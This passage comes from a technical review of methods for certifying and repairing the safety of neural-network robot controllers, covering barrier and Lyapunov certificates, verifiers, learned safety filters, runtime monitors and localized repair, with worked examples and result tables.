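where γ is a non-negative factor that the optimiser picks for each triangle, b is the steepest slope of h and c is at least the length of the triangle's longest side. (If the recorded actions differ between corners, c also has to cover that difference.) With b = 1, L = 1.5 and c = 0.02, the extra margin is 0.03. Triangles can be large where the condition holds easily and have to be small only where it is tight.

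Because of the margin, a robot on the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero, must be able to move inward so that the next value of h is strictly positive. In the braking example, a robot on the boundary that brakes fully keeps h at zero, so the method could certify only a somewhat smaller set for that robot.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional systems. For a system whose actions the optimiser could choose, the certified set came close to the largest possible one. They write that the standard way of building the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent methods reach 17. The proof also requires L to be large enough, but an estimate from data can be too small.

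### Searching for a counterexample

A grid check uses only the network's outputs, whereas a neural-network verifier also uses its weights. Given a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have, the verifier either finds an input that violates the property or proves that there is none. Once every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. Sixty units have about 10¹⁸ on–off combinations, so the verifier rules out large groups at once where possible.

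The program can add each violation, called a counterexample, to the training data and train again, as Chang, Roohi and Gao did with their falsifier. When the verifier finds no more counterexamples, it has proved the certificate.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, explain why a verifier needs a certificate at all. To check a run of 500 steps directly, it would have to analyse 500 linked copies of the policy network. A certificate reduces the question to a single step. Theirs covers arrival and safety together, with a function V and two levels C₁ < C₂:

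- V ≤ C₁ at every starting state;
- wherever V ≤ C₁ and the robot has not reached its goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε;
- V ≥ C₂ at every unsafe state.

V starts at or below C₁ and keeps falling until the robot arrives, so the robot cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. The robot must also arrive, because V has a lower limit and so cannot keep falling by ε forever. For the shrinking robot, let V = p², C₁ = 0.25 and let the goal be |p| ≤ 0.1. Outside the goal, each step lowers V by more than 0.0036, so the certificate proves arrival within 67 steps, though the robot needs at most eight. If the floor has a hole between p = 0.30 and p = 0.35, V is at most 0.1225 there, which violates the third condition. The program would have to find a different V, and probably a different policy.

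Mandal and colleagues make V easier to learn by fixing its value by hand in the goal and the unsafe region, so the network supplies V only for the remaining states. The third condition then holds automatically, and the verifier has less to check. For larger regions, they train a series of certificates separately and verify them together.

Mandal and colleagues applied the method to a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning, and proved that the spacecraft reaches its destination and never breaks a nonlinear speed constraint. A spacecraft suits this approach because it moves according to well-known equations, without wheel slip or footfalls. Even so, they kept the policy and certificate networks small so that verification remained manageable. Verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

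### A filter that someone could verify

Another way to make verification easier is to restrict what the network can compute. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predictive safety filter. A conventional filter of this kind uses a linear model to plan several steps ahead. It makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the whole plan within the limits. Yin and colleagues keep the form of this calculation but learn its constraints. Their filter solves

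minimise ‖a − a_prop‖² subject to Hy + Ws + b ≥ 0,

where s is the state, y is the list of planned actions and a is the first of them. PPO learns the numbers in H, W and b, with rewards for staying within the limits and for changing the proposed action as little as possible. Training therefore needs a simulator or a real system, but no equations.

Verifying the finished filter means searching for the state and proposed action that would take the next state farthest outside the safe set. Because the solution of a quadratic program satisfies a known set of algebraic equations and inequalities, the whole search can be written as a single polynomial problem. This problem is hard to solve exactly, but a standard relaxation gives a bound on the worst case. If the bound shows that the next state never leaves the safe set, the filter is safe for every state in that set and every proposed action.

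However, this check computes the next state from a linear model of the system, so verifying the filter requires a model even though training it does not. The check also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, whereas Yin and colleagues say that about ten solver steps are enough in practice. They report how often the filter violated its limits in tests, but they do not report computing a certificate for any of their systems.

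A certificate may be hard to obtain even for one of those systems, a discrete version of the braking robot whose position and speed must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. At position 0.5 and speed 0.5, the next position is 1.0 whatever the filter does, so no filter can pass the check for the whole permitted range. The designer would first have to find a smaller safe set. This is the problem Kim describes, and here it arises in a method that offers a formal certificate.

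On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with the noisiest proposals, the learned filter never violated the limits in 100 episodes. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter violated them in 9.56% of steps, and the conventional filter failed because its solver found no solution. The learned filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional one.

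### Retraining on what a monitor finds

Often nobody has equations for the robot's motion that are accurate enough for a proof. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume only that they can run the system and observe its states. They start with a policy and a barrier network trained by another method, use monitors to record the states where something goes wrong, and retrain both networks on those states. Unlike a safety filter, the monitors don't change the robot's actions.

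Yu and colleagues monitor the certificate as well as collisions. Recording only collisions would be simpler, but the mistake that makes a car hit a wall happens several seconds earlier, and the collision state alone does not identify it.

Their first monitor, CertPM, flags a state if it lies in a hazard, if h is negative there, or if h falls too fast. The barrier rule is dh/dt + h ≥ 0, and the monitor estimates dh/dt from the next observation. If h drops from 0.50 to 0.44 in 0.1 seconds, dh/dt is −0.6 and the sum is −0.1, so the monitor flags the state. A version for Lyapunov functions checks that V keeps falling, so it can flag a state where V doesn't fall, even though no finite run can prove that a robot will never reach its goal.

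The second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon a violation could happen. It looks for the accelerations, up to a fixed limit, that would bring the robot into a hazard in the shortest time. It does the same for states where h is negative and for states where h breaks the barrier rule. A drone hovering 10 metres from an obstacle, with a limit of 2 metres per second squared, could reach the obstacle in 3.2 seconds. If it were already flying toward the obstacle at 5 metres per second, it could get there in 1.5 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the monitor flags only the second case. (The printed formula flags times above the threshold, but the description makes clear that it should flag times below it.)

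Yu and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. The drone's policy and barrier came from SABLAS, the joint training method in the comparison with sequential training. The table shows averages over 50 test flights after repair.

| Data for repair | States flagged | Time outside hazards | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time the barrier rule held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
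| None | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Collisions only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, low thresholds | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| PredPM, high thresholds | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The first percentage is the share of flight time the drone spent in hazards. If a flight lasts 120 seconds, as the monitored ones did, the repair with CertPM cut that time from about seven seconds per flight to one. Monitoring the certificate clearly helped, since retraining on collisions alone left the drone in hazards for about four seconds per flight. The number of flagged states made little difference.

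The repaired barrier is less convincing because it must have counted some collisions as safe. A valid h is negative in every hazard, and the drone spent 0.87% of its time in hazards, yet h was non-negative 100% of the time. This error does not show up in the last two columns, because a function equal to 1 everywhere would score 100% in both.

In a second test, a ship's policy already avoided other ships almost all the time, but its barrier often violated the conditions. Yu and colleagues retrained only the barrier, using 15,000 monitored runs and then another 20,000, and violations became much rarer. After 25,000 runs, a Lyapunov function V trained for the drone decreased 91% of the time, up from 83%.

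The procedure can continue until the monitor flags nothing more, but that is not a proof. Yu and colleagues say they guarantee nothing about the repaired networks, which could in principle perform worse than the originals, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method only for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

### Changing the certificate only near a new obstacle

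A new obstacle, such as a crate left in the robot's path, invalidates even a proved certificate. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore the proof by changing the certificate, and if necessary the policy, only in a box around the obstacle. The method is intended for robots that inspect mines and similar places, where most of the surroundings stay the same for long periods.

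Outside the box, the robot keeps its old barrier h_old. Inside, it uses c·h_new, where c is a positive constant. Multiplying a barrier by such a constant does not affect its validity, so one can choose c to make the two parts fit together. Suppose that h must keep at least 90% of its value at each step. For steps that cross the edge of the box, Lv and colleagues require

c · (lowest h_new just after entering) ≥ 0.9 · (highest h_old just before entering),
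(lowest h_old just after leaving) ≥ 0.9 · c · (highest h_new just before leaving).

For example, if h_old is at most 0.5 just before the robot enters and h_new is at least 0.1 just after, c must be at least 4.5. If h_new is at most 0.05 just before the robot leaves and h_old is at least 0.3 just after, c can be at most 6.7. Any value between these limits joins the two barriers. If h_new could be as high as 0.1 before the robot leaves, c would have to be at most 3.3, and the repair would fail. The test is stricter than necessary, because the highest and lowest values may belong to different crossings.

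To apply the test, the program computes which states the robot can be in when it crosses the edge, and bounds the two barriers there with the grid argument. Finding h_new takes up to three stages:

1. The program keeps the policy and replaces only the last layer of a barrier network. This layer is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute, and the program takes those features from an existing certificate, shifted and stretched to fit the box. With a fixed policy, the next state from each grid point is known. Every condition is then a linear inequality in the weights, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy all the conditions or shows that no permitted weights do.
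2. If the first stage fails, the program also adjusts the policy inside the box. It uses the total violation left over from the linear program as a loss, changes the policy to reduce it, and solves the linear program again.
3. If the second stage runs out of time, the program trains a new policy and a new barrier, but only for the box.

The first stage can succeed only if the policy it uses already avoids the obstacle, since no barrier can be valid for a policy that drives the robot into it.

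Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small benchmark systems: B1, B2, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles to each, one after another, and compared the repair with retraining the whole policy and certificate. The times in the table include verification.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
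| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Hill-climbing car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. The first stage was enough in 15 cases and the second in three more, while the first obstacle for the car and the first for the pendulum needed the third stage. Full retraining succeeded within its two-hour limit in only three cases, and its failure in the other 17 is a stronger result for repair than the average speedup of 17.3 times that Lv and colleagues report. That average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, in which repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster.

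After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original policies. Some loss is unavoidable if the robot has to make detours, and the figure combines this with any loss caused by the repair itself.

Later repairs were quick mainly because they reused the features of an earlier repair. When the program took features from the original certificate instead, the first two stages failed for every obstacle on the car and the pendulum. With the box at 60% of its usual size, all three stages failed on all four systems, probably because the box left too little room to avoid the obstacle. At 140%, the first stage was no longer enough on any of them.

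Lv and colleagues also compared the repair with a runtime monitor that replaces unsafe actions at every encounter. On B1 with one new obstacle, the monitor used 270 seconds of computing time over 200 runs, while the one-time repair took 68 seconds. The monitor's total exceeds the repair's after about 50 runs, or about 133 for the pendulum. Lv and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only for changes that last. Repairs took up to 16 minutes. During a repair, the robot has no valid certificate near the obstacle and would have to stop, keep away or rely on a monitor.

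### Assumptions about the dynamics, the state and the map

Each of these methods takes something about the robot or its surroundings as given.

| Method | Dynamics | State estimate | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | Unknown, but with a known limit on how fast the next state changes | Exact recorded states | Known limits on the state |
| Mandal and colleagues | Known exactly | Exact | Known and fixed |
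| Yin and colleagues, certificate | Known and linear | Exact | Known linear limits on state and action |
| Yu and colleagues, no proof | Unknown, but someone can run the system | Exact, including the nearest obstacles | Known rule for what counts as unsafe |
| Lv and colleagues | Known, with known limits on how fast they change | Exact | New obstacle correctly detected and fixed |

A correct proof can fail to guarantee safety on the real robot if the dynamics model is wrong. In the braking example, the robot at p = 0.5 with speed 1 can only just stop before the wall. If worn brakes reduce its braking rate from 1 to 0.8, it needs 0.625 units to stop instead of 0.5 and hits the wall, even though h was not negative. A designer can allow for this by proving safety with the weaker brakes from the start, but this makes the safe set smaller.

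Errors in the state estimate have a similar effect. Lv and colleagues do not address perception errors, sensor noise or model errors, but they point out that the hazards or grid margins can be enlarged to allow for such errors if their maximum size is known. In the attacks on *HiSaRL*, a position error of 4 centimetres was enough to cause the first collision. To allow for errors up to that size, every hazard would have to grow by 4 centimetres on each side. Larger margins do not help if the robot's sensors miss an obstacle completely, as the quadruped's ray network did in the dim corridor.

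All the methods in the table except Yu and colleagues' also describe motion as a series of separate steps. If the shrinking robot starts at p = 0.45, it moves to 0.36 and then to 0.288. Neither position lies in the hole between 0.30 and 0.35, so this path could count as safe under a step-by-step certificate, even though a real robot would have to cross the hole. A designer who notices the problem can solve it by using shorter steps or treating the hazard as wider. Kim recommends that every safety claim specify whether it covers continuous motion or only the sampled moments.
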